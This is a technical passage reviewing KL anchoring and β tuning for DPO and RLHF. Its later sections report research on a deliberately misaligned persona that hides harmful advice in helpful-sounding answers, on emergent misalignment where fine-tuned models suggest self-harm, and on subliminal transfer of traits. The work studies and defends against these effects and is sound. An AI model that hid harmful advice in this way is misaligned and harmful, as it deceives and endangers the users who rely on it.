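| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty made the model write less, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and its tendency to give way to users did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to treat the absence of hedging as confidence.

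They also work out a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the features follow a normal distribution under the reference. Let $a$ be the reward for one standard deviation of length and $\rho_{12}$ the correlation between length and confidence in the reference's responses. Removing the reward for length changes average confidence by

$$-\frac{\rho_{12}\,a}{\beta}$$

standard deviations. If the reference's shorter responses are also its more confident ones, the correlation is negative and confidence rises. With a correlation of −0.5 and $a$ = β = 0.1, it rises by half a standard deviation. A lower β makes the side effect larger.

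The experiment used reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens in DPO, although the theory does extend to it. At the exact optimum, Park and colleagues' length term has the same effect as a fixed penalty per token, but a real DPO run may not reach that optimum. SamPO and length-normalised DPO change the loss in other ways, so only a comparison of the trained policies can show their effect.

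Tests on stored responses aren't enough to show whether a correction helps. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can give identical results on a fixed test set but help with one reference model and do harm with another. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed was reported in enough detail to rule this out. They recommend testing a correction with at least two reference models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness on responses the trained model writes. The same checks suit a summed KL penalty, since it also penalises every extra token.

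## How strong should the anchor be, and to which model?

No single value of β or λ suits every run, so developers have to find the right strength by measuring output quality at different KL divergences from the original model. The model the policy starts from is a reasonable default reference, although it slows learning on pairs that it ranks wrongly. Updating the reference during training has raised benchmark scores in several experiments, but it also removes the limit on how far the policy can drift from the original model.

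### Comparing runs at equal KL

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. Comparing different methods is even harder, because β has a different scale in each loss (length normalisation alone changes it by a factor of ten or more). If one method beats another at β = 0.1, it may simply have drifted from the reference model by a more favourable amount.

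Plotting quality against KL from the reference model allows a fairer comparison of methods. Each checkpoint of each run is one point, and the points from runs with different β, λ or training time trace out a curve, which is higher for a better method. Suppose method A wins 50% of comparisons at 20 nats and method B wins 54% at 40 nats. If A also reaches 54% when trained further, to 40 nats, then B's higher win rate came only from moving further from the reference model.

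Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty in reinforcement learning in 2022. At a given KL, the penalty raised the score from the imperfect reward model but did not measurably raise the true score. In their setup, it mainly determined where on the curve of true score against KL a run ended. Whether this also holds for DPO is still open, because Song and colleagues compared HyPO with plain DPO at only one value of β.

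### How much drift the data can justify

With more preference data, a policy can move further before its learned preferences become unreliable, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit in a simplified model where each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, the average gain in reward over the reference is at most

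$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. The best of $n$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and always picking the best of $n$ samples costs at most $\log n$ nats. Once the policy has picked the best response it has information about, further drift gains nothing.

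For 93,000 comparisons and $p=1$, the useful budget is about 12 nats. Ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats and raises the maximum gain by 9%. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a prompt, the budget falls to about 5 nats.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and smaller models learned from those labels. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted significantly better than linear or square-root growth in $M$.

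These figures aren't targets for DPO. Aouad and colleagues used separate reward models, and their theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about similar responses, whereas language models do generalise. The theory also assumes that all of the policy's KL divergence comes from selecting better responses. Song and colleagues' DPO runs on about 93,000 pairs drifted by 45 and 69 nats, so a large part of that drift may reflect changes that nobody's preferences supported. In practice, a much larger dataset justifies only a slightly looser anchor.

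### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with the variation between seeds by choosing a target KL and adjusting β after every update:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

If the target KL is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the controller raises β by 1%. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so β takes at least 35 updates to double. Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that recipes that still use a KL penalty have mostly returned to a small fixed β. TRL, a training library, no longer includes its version of the controller.

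The controller doesn't transfer directly to DPO. For a fixed gap between the log-ratios, raising β increases a pair's weight in the DPO loss until the margin reaches about 1.28, and lowers it after that. A DPO controller that raises β because KL is too high could therefore speed up drift at first. The same formula suits DPO better with an explicit λ in place of β, because raising λ always strengthens the pull towards the reference model, but the published DPO schemes adjust β.

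Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, started from an experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data. They kept the original pairs as a "low gap" dataset and made a "high gap" one by replacing the rejected responses with output from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model. On the low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of Pythia-1.4B from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap pairs, a higher β helped. Their method therefore sets β for each batch:

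$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+\alpha\,(\bar M-M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average reward margin, $M_0$ is a running average of past margins and $\beta_0$ is usually 0.1. With α = 0.5, a batch whose margin is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.125. A filter also favours pairs with margins near the running average, since a very large margin suggests that the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a very negative one suggests that the pair is mislabelled. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% on Pythia models of three sizes. They adjusted β for each batch because adjusting it for each pair could make training unstable.

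Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, do set it for each pair, in a method called ε-DPO:

1. Compute the next-token scores (logits) of the policy and the reference along both responses, as DPO does anyway.
2. Approximate a policy trained at a slightly lower β by pushing the policy's logits further from the reference's, and one trained at a slightly higher β by pulling them closer.
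3. Under all three policies, compute how much more likely the chosen response is than the rejected one.
4. If this difference grows steadily as β falls, use the lower β for the pair. If it grows steadily as β rises, use the higher one. Otherwise leave β alone.
5. Take the update, then make the average of the batch's values the new starting β.

With β = 0.1 and a perturbation of 1%, the two alternative values of β are about 0.099 and 0.101. The method needs no extra passes through either model.

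The test turns out to be closely related to the sign of the margin. Let $k(y)$ be the sum of next-token reverse KL divergences along a stored response. For a small perturbation ε, lowering β changes the difference in step 3 by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-k(y_w)+k(y_l)\big]$$

If the two $k$ terms are similar, ε-DPO lowers β for pairs with a positive margin and raises it for pairs with a negative one. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that pairs given a higher β had smaller margins on average.

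On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε-DPO won 46.4% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after length correction, against 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 36.7% against DPO's 32.6%. MT-Bench scores were equal at 8.0. The DPO and β-DPO results come from earlier papers, so differences in training setup may account for some of the gap. Lee and colleagues also plotted quality against KL divergence for Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue data at four values of β. ε-DPO reached a higher peak than DPO.

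Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines two feedback loops in DualLoop-DPO. The fast loop multiplies β by $1+4H$, where $H$ measures the uncertainty of the current batch, so an $H$ of 0.5 triples β. The slow loop tracks a smoothed average of KL and multiplies the underlying β by

$$\exp\Big(0.01\times\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{avg}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}\Big)$$

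at each step. When KL is twice its target, β rises by 1%. The loop ignores deviations of less than 10% and keeps the underlying β between 0.05 and 2.

In comparisons judged by two language models, DualLoop-DPO's responses beat those of DPO with a fixed β 86.3% of the time. The win rate was 78% without smoothing and 80% without the fast loop. But Chai trained on only about 300 pairs, for 120 steps with one random seed. The fixed β was 0.2, the highest of the three values tried, so a higher value might have done better. DualLoop-DPO's win rate against β-DPO also varied by judge, from 63.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 91.3% with GPT-4o-mini.

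| Method | What it measures | When β rises |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 controller | KL on new responses | KL is above target |
| β-DPO | Average margin of the batch | The margin is above its running average |
| ε-DPO | Each pair's response to a small change in β | Moving towards the reference would separate the pair better |
| DualLoop-DPO | Batch uncertainty and smoothed KL | The batch is uncertain, or KL is above target |

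### Should ambiguous pairs count for more?

β-DPO lowers β when margins are small, while ε-DPO and DualLoop-DPO tend to raise it. At a margin of zero, a pair's weight is β/2, so β-DPO gives ambiguous batches less weight and the other two methods give them more.

Part of the disagreement is about what β does. Wu and colleagues say a low β allows aggressive updates, which is true over a whole run, while Chai says it produces weak gradients, which is true at the start. Chai also says a high β causes excessive drift, yet the slow loop raises β when drift is too high. That loop can restrain drift only once enough pairs have margins above about 1.28, and many pairs may still be below that after 120 steps.

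The more important disagreement is about why a pair is ambiguous. Extra weight helps if 95% of people prefer the chosen response and the model hasn't yet learned this, but if people are divided, it makes the policy fit the single recorded vote. The margin can't distinguish these cases, though repeated labels could. In a small check, Chai had responses to 90 prompts judged three times. About 7% of the verdicts changed, whether uncertainty was high or low, which suggests that uncertain examples weren't especially noisy. However, a model gave those verdicts, and human labels may behave differently.

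Neither Wu and colleagues nor Chai reports quality at equal KL divergence from the reference model, so a developer should tune a fixed β properly before adopting any of these schemes.

### When the reference ranks a pair wrongly

A pair can have a positive margin while the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability, and DPO then stops learning from the pair too early. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, and training moves them to −50 and −45. At β = 0.1 the margin is 1.5, and the logistic factor in the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, although the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

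Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference. DPO's loss depends on $\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, and their correction changes it to

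$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\}]\big)$$

If the reference ranks the pair correctly, nothing changes. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss treats it as neutral. In the example, the factor becomes 0.62 instead of 0.18, so the pair keeps most of its influence. (The method is called Hybrid-DPO and its authors also shorten it to HyPO, but it has nothing to do with Song and colleagues' KL penalty.)

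A better reference doesn't remove the problem. Even a Llama model already trained with SimPO gave the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. That figure doesn't measure how often the model misjudged quality, because these are probabilities of whole responses, and a good 400-token answer will almost always have a lower probability than a poor 100-token one. For such pairs, the correction keeps raising the long response's probability relative to the short one's until the long response is more likely, which could encourage wordiness.

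The benchmark results on this risk are mixed. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Hybrid-DPO's AlpacaEval win rate was 16.5 percentage points above DPO's before length correction but only 3.8 points above it afterwards, which suggests that its answers were longer. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gain rose from 4.9 points before correction to 8.6 afterwards.

Those runs also used a SimPO-trained reference and an extra fixed margin. When Yuan and colleagues removed both from the Llama runs, the average AlpacaEval score fell by 4.2 points but remained 4.7 points above DPO's. In a simpler comparison with identical settings, the correction raised the share of evaluation pairs in which the chosen response was more likely than the rejected one from 55.9% to 60.4%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can amplify noise when the reference disagrees with an incorrect label.

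### A reference that lacks the desired behaviour

A more extreme problem arises when the reference almost never produces the behaviour developers want. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that this often happens after distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one and tends to lose the larger model's rarer behaviours. It identifies two obstacles to recovering the missing behaviour: the policy rarely generates it, so it seldom appears in new training data, and the anchor discourages the policy from learning it.

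The first obstacle is convincing for methods that sample from the policy. The second depends on β and the strength of the preference. In RLHF, the penalty for raising a response's probability by a factor of $e^{20}$ is 2 units of reward at β = 0.1, which a strong preference could outweigh. For DPO, Cha and Cho show that a pair's gradient vanishes if the reference makes the chosen response very unlikely while the policy assigns both responses about the same probability. But training normally starts with the policy as a copy of the reference, so the margin is zero and the gradient fades only as the policy corrects the ranking. DPO can therefore still teach the missing behaviour, at least in part, if the dataset contains it.

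Cha and Cho compared aligning a model before distilling it with distilling it first. In a toy problem with eight clusters of points, the larger model covered six clusters and the distilled one three or four. Aligning first gave higher rewards and more consistent results over 20 seeds, with both reinforcement learning and DPO. They found a similar advantage with SmolLM2 language models when they compared aligning a 360-million-parameter model first with aligning the 135-million-parameter model distilled from it.

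The language-model test has two confounds. The model aligned first was larger, and the reward came from a third model distilled from that larger model, so the target was already close to the larger model. The result supports checking whether a reference can produce the desired behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the anchor.

### Moving the reference

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) updates the reference during DPO in one of two ways. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update moves the reference's parameters a fraction α of the way towards the policy's at every step. After a hard update, every margin returns to zero and every pair regains its full weight, including pairs that DPO had stopped learning from too early.

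They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback with α = 0.8 or τ = 32. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length:

| Reference | Base model: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Instruct model: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (DPO) | 18.2% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| Soft updates | 27.3% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| Hard updates | 27.7% | 20.2% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

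The gains are large for the base model, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, and small for the instruct model. The instruct model's AlpacaEval score rose by about 9 points before length correction, so much of that gain probably came from longer answers. The DPO scores come from an earlier paper, but Yuan and colleagues later measured 24.3% for DPO and 31.8% for moving references with the same base model, which is still a substantial improvement.

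The update speed needs to be chosen carefully. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, soft updates at α = 0.8 won 19.0% of comparisons with plain DPO and lost 75.4%. At α = 0.6, they won 46.6% and lost 41.2%. However, α = 0.8 worked well on Llama.

With a moving reference, the anchor limits how far the policy moves between updates but not how far it moves in total. Suppose each stage between hard updates reaches the exact optimum for the same reward $r$. After $N$ stages the policy is proportional to

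$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{N r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. This is what a single stage at β/N would give, so ten stages at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at 0.01. With soft updates at α = 0.8, the reference follows so closely behind the policy that margins stay near zero, and drift depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

Real runs don't reach these optima, so a moving reference could still be better than a low β. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that it is. They plotted GPT-4's quality ratings against KL from the original model for Pythia-2.8B, and moving references scored higher than DPO at large KL. With Gemma-2-2B, however, Lee and colleagues found that moving references drifted further than DPO and did worse than ε-DPO at equal KL. The two studies used different models, judges and prompts, so it is still unclear whether a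 moving reference is better. Either way, a developer should keep a copy of the original model and measure KL from it, because KL from the latest reference will look small however far the policy has moved.

### Anchoring to two models at once

Anchoring to both the original model and the current policy allows some movement of the reference while keeping total drift limited. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use the penalty

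$$\beta\,\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the current update. Up to a constant for each prompt, this equals β times the KL from a single reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. If the original gives a response 50% and the current policy gives it 90%, with only one alternative, the combined reference gives it 75% at α = 0.5 and 88% at α = 0.1.

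Repeating the update with a fixed reward leads to a stable policy, the same one that is optimal when the only anchor is to the original model, with a coefficient of αβ. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this coefficient is 0.005, so the long-run anchor is weak. It exists for any positive α, but at α = 0 it disappears and the policy can keep moving indefinitely. Experiments by He and colleagues showed signs of this. Lowering α improved performance, but at α = 0 the model wrote needlessly long responses and failed to end 8% of them.

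He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with new responses at every step and a larger Qwen model as the judge of quality. Averaged over summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, their method beat the original model 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, the strongest alternative. Most of the advantage came from summarisation (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were almost equal on harmlessness. They also report higher reward at equal KL, but for their own method they measured KL from the combined reference. That reference moves with the policy, so this result doesn't show that their method gained more reward for the same distance from the original model.

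*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves the same result for any number of references. The combined reference is a weighted geometric mean, so any one model can sharply lower a response's probability. If one model gives a response a probability of 50% and another gives it one in a million, equal weights produce about 0.07% before normalisation. Adding a reference that produces a behaviour the others lack therefore helps less than it would with an ordinary average.

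The combination is easy to implement for DPO. The normalising constant cancels as in plain DPO, so the code just replaces the reference log-probability with a weighted average of the models' log-probabilities. But the experiments by He and colleagues used newly generated responses, so they don't show how well this would work on stored pairs alone.

### A tuning procedure

1. **Check the reference.** Sample responses to a few hundred prompts and confirm that the desired behaviour appears at least occasionally. Count how many training pairs the reference ranks wrongly, separately for pairs of similar length.
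2. **Sweep β with λ = 0.** Four values, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, cover most of the useful range for plain DPO. Save a checkpoint after every tenth of a pass, since quality can peak within the first quarter.
3. **Add the penalty.** At the best one or two values of β, try λ = 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003 for reverse KL summed over short responses. Start lower for long ones.
4. **Measure every checkpoint on the same held-out prompts.** Log KL from the original model per response and per token, mean length, the chosen and rejected rewards, pair accuracy, and quality according to a judge that played no part in training. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.
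5. **Plot quality against KL for all the runs together.** Keep the penalty only if its points lie above those from plain DPO, or if it reaches the same quality more reliably.
6. **Stop a run when quality has fallen at two successive checkpoints by more than the noise while KL is still rising.** Among checkpoints whose quality is within the noise of the best, choose the one with the lowest KL.
7. **Repeat the chosen setting with at least three seeds.** If the final KL varies widely, choose the checkpoint by its KL instead of its step number, or use a controller on λ.

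## Does anchoring preserve the rest of the model's behaviour?

Low KL from the reference model on the training prompts is only weak evidence that the model's behaviour on other prompts is unchanged. A penalty can still limit side effects on those prompts, because the same parameters produce all of the model's responses. In supervised fine-tuning, a penalty has reduced one harmful side effect by about 90%, but the model also learned less. The evidence from DPO is much weaker, because the main study that used an explicit penalty reports no comparison with and without it.

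A small KL does give a guarantee on the prompts where the developer measures it. Suppose the reference insults the user in 0.1% of its responses to some set of prompts, and the policy does so in 20%. Whatever else has changed, the reverse KL on those prompts is at least

$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.001}+0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.999}\approx 0.88\text{ nats}$$

A measured KL of 0.3 nats would therefore rule out such a change. The 27 nats measured for Song and colleagues' smaller HyPO model gives no useful guarantee, because even very rare behaviour could have become universal.

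Averaging the KL over prompts also hides changes that affect only a few of them. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is about medicine, and the policy always responds to these prompts with an answer that the reference gave 1% of the time. The KL on those prompts is 4.6 nats, but they add only 0.005 nats to the average. The average also leaves out any changes on prompts outside the measured set.

### Character training with DPO

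Character training gives an AI assistant a consistent persona. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas. These included sarcastic and loving personas, a "flourishing" one that puts humanity's wellbeing first, and a deliberately misaligned one that hides harmful advice in helpful-sounding answers.

Each persona had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and its answers became the chosen responses. The model being trained answered the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers became the rejected responses. The training data averaged about 6 million tokens for each combination of model and persona.

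The loss combined DPO at β = 0.1, a supervised loss on the chosen responses with a weight of 0.1, and a per-token KL penalty "for stability". Applying the penalty per token avoids penalising responses just for being long. Neither the main description of the method nor the appendix on this stage specifies the penalty's coefficient, its direction or the responses it covers. Because a different model wrote the chosen responses, the supervised term pulls the policy away from the reference while the KL term pulls it back.

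A second stage used ordinary supervised training on 12,000 transcripts in which the model reflected on its own character or talked to a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues mention no KL penalty for this stage. They then merged the results of both stages and tested the combined model on standard benchmarks:

| | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
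| Llama, WinoGrande | 72.6 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.8 |
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, WinoGrande | 59.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, WinoGrande | 61.2 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

The MMLU scores support Maiya and colleagues' conclusion that only the misaligned persona changed capabilities notably, but the full table does not. The misaligned persona's effect may be by design, since its constitution prescribes misleading answers. Qwen's TruthfulQA score, however, fell by about 7 points with both benign personas, several times the standard error of 1.2, and its WinoGrande score rose by more than 10. The rise may be welcome, but it is still a change in behaviour that the training didn't target.

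They suggest that capabilities changed little partly because they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA, β, the supervised term and the KL penalty all acted at once, and none of the main experiments omits the penalty, so its separate effect is unknown.

The robustness tests measured how thoroughly the persona had replaced the model's default manner, which is almost the opposite of preservation. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, and the trained model continued after the prompt "Tell me more." A classifier then tried to identify the persona. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. After the DPO stage alone, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so the models returned to their old manner more often before the second stage. In another,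 the researchers told the models in eight different ways to drop any role-play. On average, the trained models kept their personas better than models that had only a system prompt or activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state.

The change also went beyond the traits in the constitutions. Maiya and colleagues had each model repeatedly choose between two of about 150 traits, and ranked the traits by how often it chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The models also came to avoid traits opposed to the ones in their constitution, although the constitutions described only the desired traits. A penalty strong enough to preserve the original manner everywhere would have prevented the training from achieving its purpose.

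Later work has made KL divergence the whole objective. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, had the model respond to a prompt and had a frozen copy of it, with a constitution $c$ in its instructions, score the response. Training minimised

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,x)\big)$$

This pulls the policy towards the original model's behaviour under the constitution, so it doesn't hold the policy near the original model's ordinary behaviour.

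The constitution described moderate risk aversion, such as preferring a certain \$40 to a coin flip for \$100, but preferring a 75% chance of \$600 to a certain \$5. Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, on 960 open-ended situations. All four models came to favour immediate rewards more, although the training was about risk. The largest Gemma model also became too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion.

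The study's DPO baseline, trained on 600 pairs of answers to questions with a fixed menu of options, had a different side effect. When the researchers removed the menu and asked the models to divide a budget freely, the DPO models often answered in the training format and staked everything on the gamble. Models with supervised training on the same kind of question often did the same. The researchers don't say whether an explicit penalty would have prevented this.

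### Penalties against emergent misalignment

The clearest measurements of how well anchoring protects the rest of a model's behaviour come from supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the task a model was trained on. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

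In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, with 5,400 examples in each set. One defence added a KL penalty towards the original model with λ = 0.1, computed on the training responses. Another mixed in 5% more examples, pairing harmless prompts from a general dataset with the original model's own answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

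| | Unrelated questions: no defence | KL penalty | Original's answers | Training domain: no defence | KL penalty | Original's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 54.1 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 22.5 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.2 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

The KL penalty cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 91% or 92% on every dataset. It also reduced them in the training domain, to between 38% and 69% of the level without the penalty. That may be welcome when the task is harmful, but the penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems that swap the meanings of the operators, so that a plus sign might mean division. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 30% and 38% on the three versions with swapped operators.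 With the penalty, accuracy stayed at its starting level of 0% or 1%.

The penalty did much less harm on other tasks. On questions in Faroese, which the original model answered with 0% accuracy, the penalised model reached 44.6% and the unpenalised one 41.6%. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 87.7% with a penalty and to 90.7% without one. The penalty seems to do most harm when the original model already assigns high probability to a different answer.

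The size of λ doesn't obviously explain the total failure on swapped operators. Suppose the supervised loss and the KL term are on the same scale, and every example with a given prefix has the same next token. With forward KL, the best next-token distribution is

$$\pi^*=\frac{\delta+\lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}{1+\lambda}$$

where δ puts all its probability on the recorded token. At λ = 0.1, that token gets at least 91%. With reverse KL it gets about 69%, even if the reference gave it a probability of one in a million. Either way, the policy should usually produce the new answer. The code may have scaled the two terms differently, or training may have stopped well short of the optimum, so developers can't assume that 0.1 is a mild setting in their own code.

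The protection may also end when the penalty is removed. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that misalignment spread after minimal further training without the penalty. The penalty limits the data's influence only while it is applied, so it doesn't restrain later training on similar examples. A company that lets customers fine-tune an anchored model would have to apply the penalty during that fine-tuning too.

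Emergent misalignment is sensitive to details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. The apparent recovery resulted largely from a difference in response length, and once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Kaczér and colleagues ran each setting in the table only once, so the large reductions are more reliable than the smaller differences between defences.

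### Which prompts should the penalty cover?

A developer who wants to preserve behaviour on ordinary requests should compute the penalty on ordinary requests. HyPO computes it on prompts from the preference dataset, where the policy is supposed to change, so it penalises intended changes as well as unintended ones. On prompts from outside the dataset, usually no change is intended, and the penalty conflicts with the preference loss only because both affect the same parameters.

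Kaczér and colleagues' second defence comes close to testing this idea. It trains the model on the original model's own answers to other prompts, which is roughly a forward-KL penalty on those prompts. This cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 75% to 98% without impairing learning in the training domain.

With the second penalty, 12% to 17% of answers to unrelated questions were incoherent, compared with at most 2.3% with the first penalty, on training text, and 11% to 23% with no defence. The two penalties differed in strength as well as in prompts, but the comparison still suggests that much of the learning lost under the first came from applying it to the text the model was supposed to learn.

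Choosing the extra examples more carefully gave the best overall results. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate example by how much lower a probability deliberately misaligned models assigned to its answer than the aligned model did. They kept the highest-scoring examples and removed refusals, which had made the model less coherent. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average, again with 5% extra data and no loss of learning in the training domain.

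Prompts that resemble the training data deserve particular attention because, in one study, they tended to draw the most harmful answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of answers after training averaged −0.73. Another possible cause is that, for the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

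Format also affects emergent misalignment. Its rate fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. A penalty that covers only short chat questions may therefore miss changes in how the model writes code or uses tools.

For DPO, a developer could use two coefficients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{preference prompts}}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{other prompts}}$$

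Both terms would use reverse KL on new responses sampled from the policy, as in HyPO. A small $\lambda_1$ would leave room to learn the preferences, and a larger $\lambda_2$ would limit changes to the model's other behaviour. The other prompts should include prompts similar to those in the preference data, everyday requests, requests the model should refuse, and long conversations. The supervised results make this approach worth trying, but they don't show how well it would work with DPO.

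Reporting KL separately for each kind of prompt is useful. Some kinds of prompt should be left out of the penalty and used as a test. The test also needs new responses from the trained policy, because a fixed set of responses can fail to reveal harm, as Lamparth and colleagues proved for bias corrections.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model can also learn habits from data that seems unrelated to them. In one subliminal learning experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls. This effect is a hard case for an anchor because filtering the text by meaning would not catch it. These experiments, like those on emergent misalignment, used supervised training.

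In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) added a forward-KL penalty on the training text, holding its weight λ at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then lowering it steadily to zero. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training on number sequences raised the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. When the teacher wrote solutions to maths problems, the increases were 3.3 and 0.9 points. Maths accuracy rose by almost as much with the penalty as without it (22.2 points against 23.0), but Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 7.3 points less with the penalty.

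They also tested when to apply the penalty. A teacher solved maths problems in French, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from the solutions. The researchers then asked the student questions in English:

| Penalty | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Full for one pass, then falling to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
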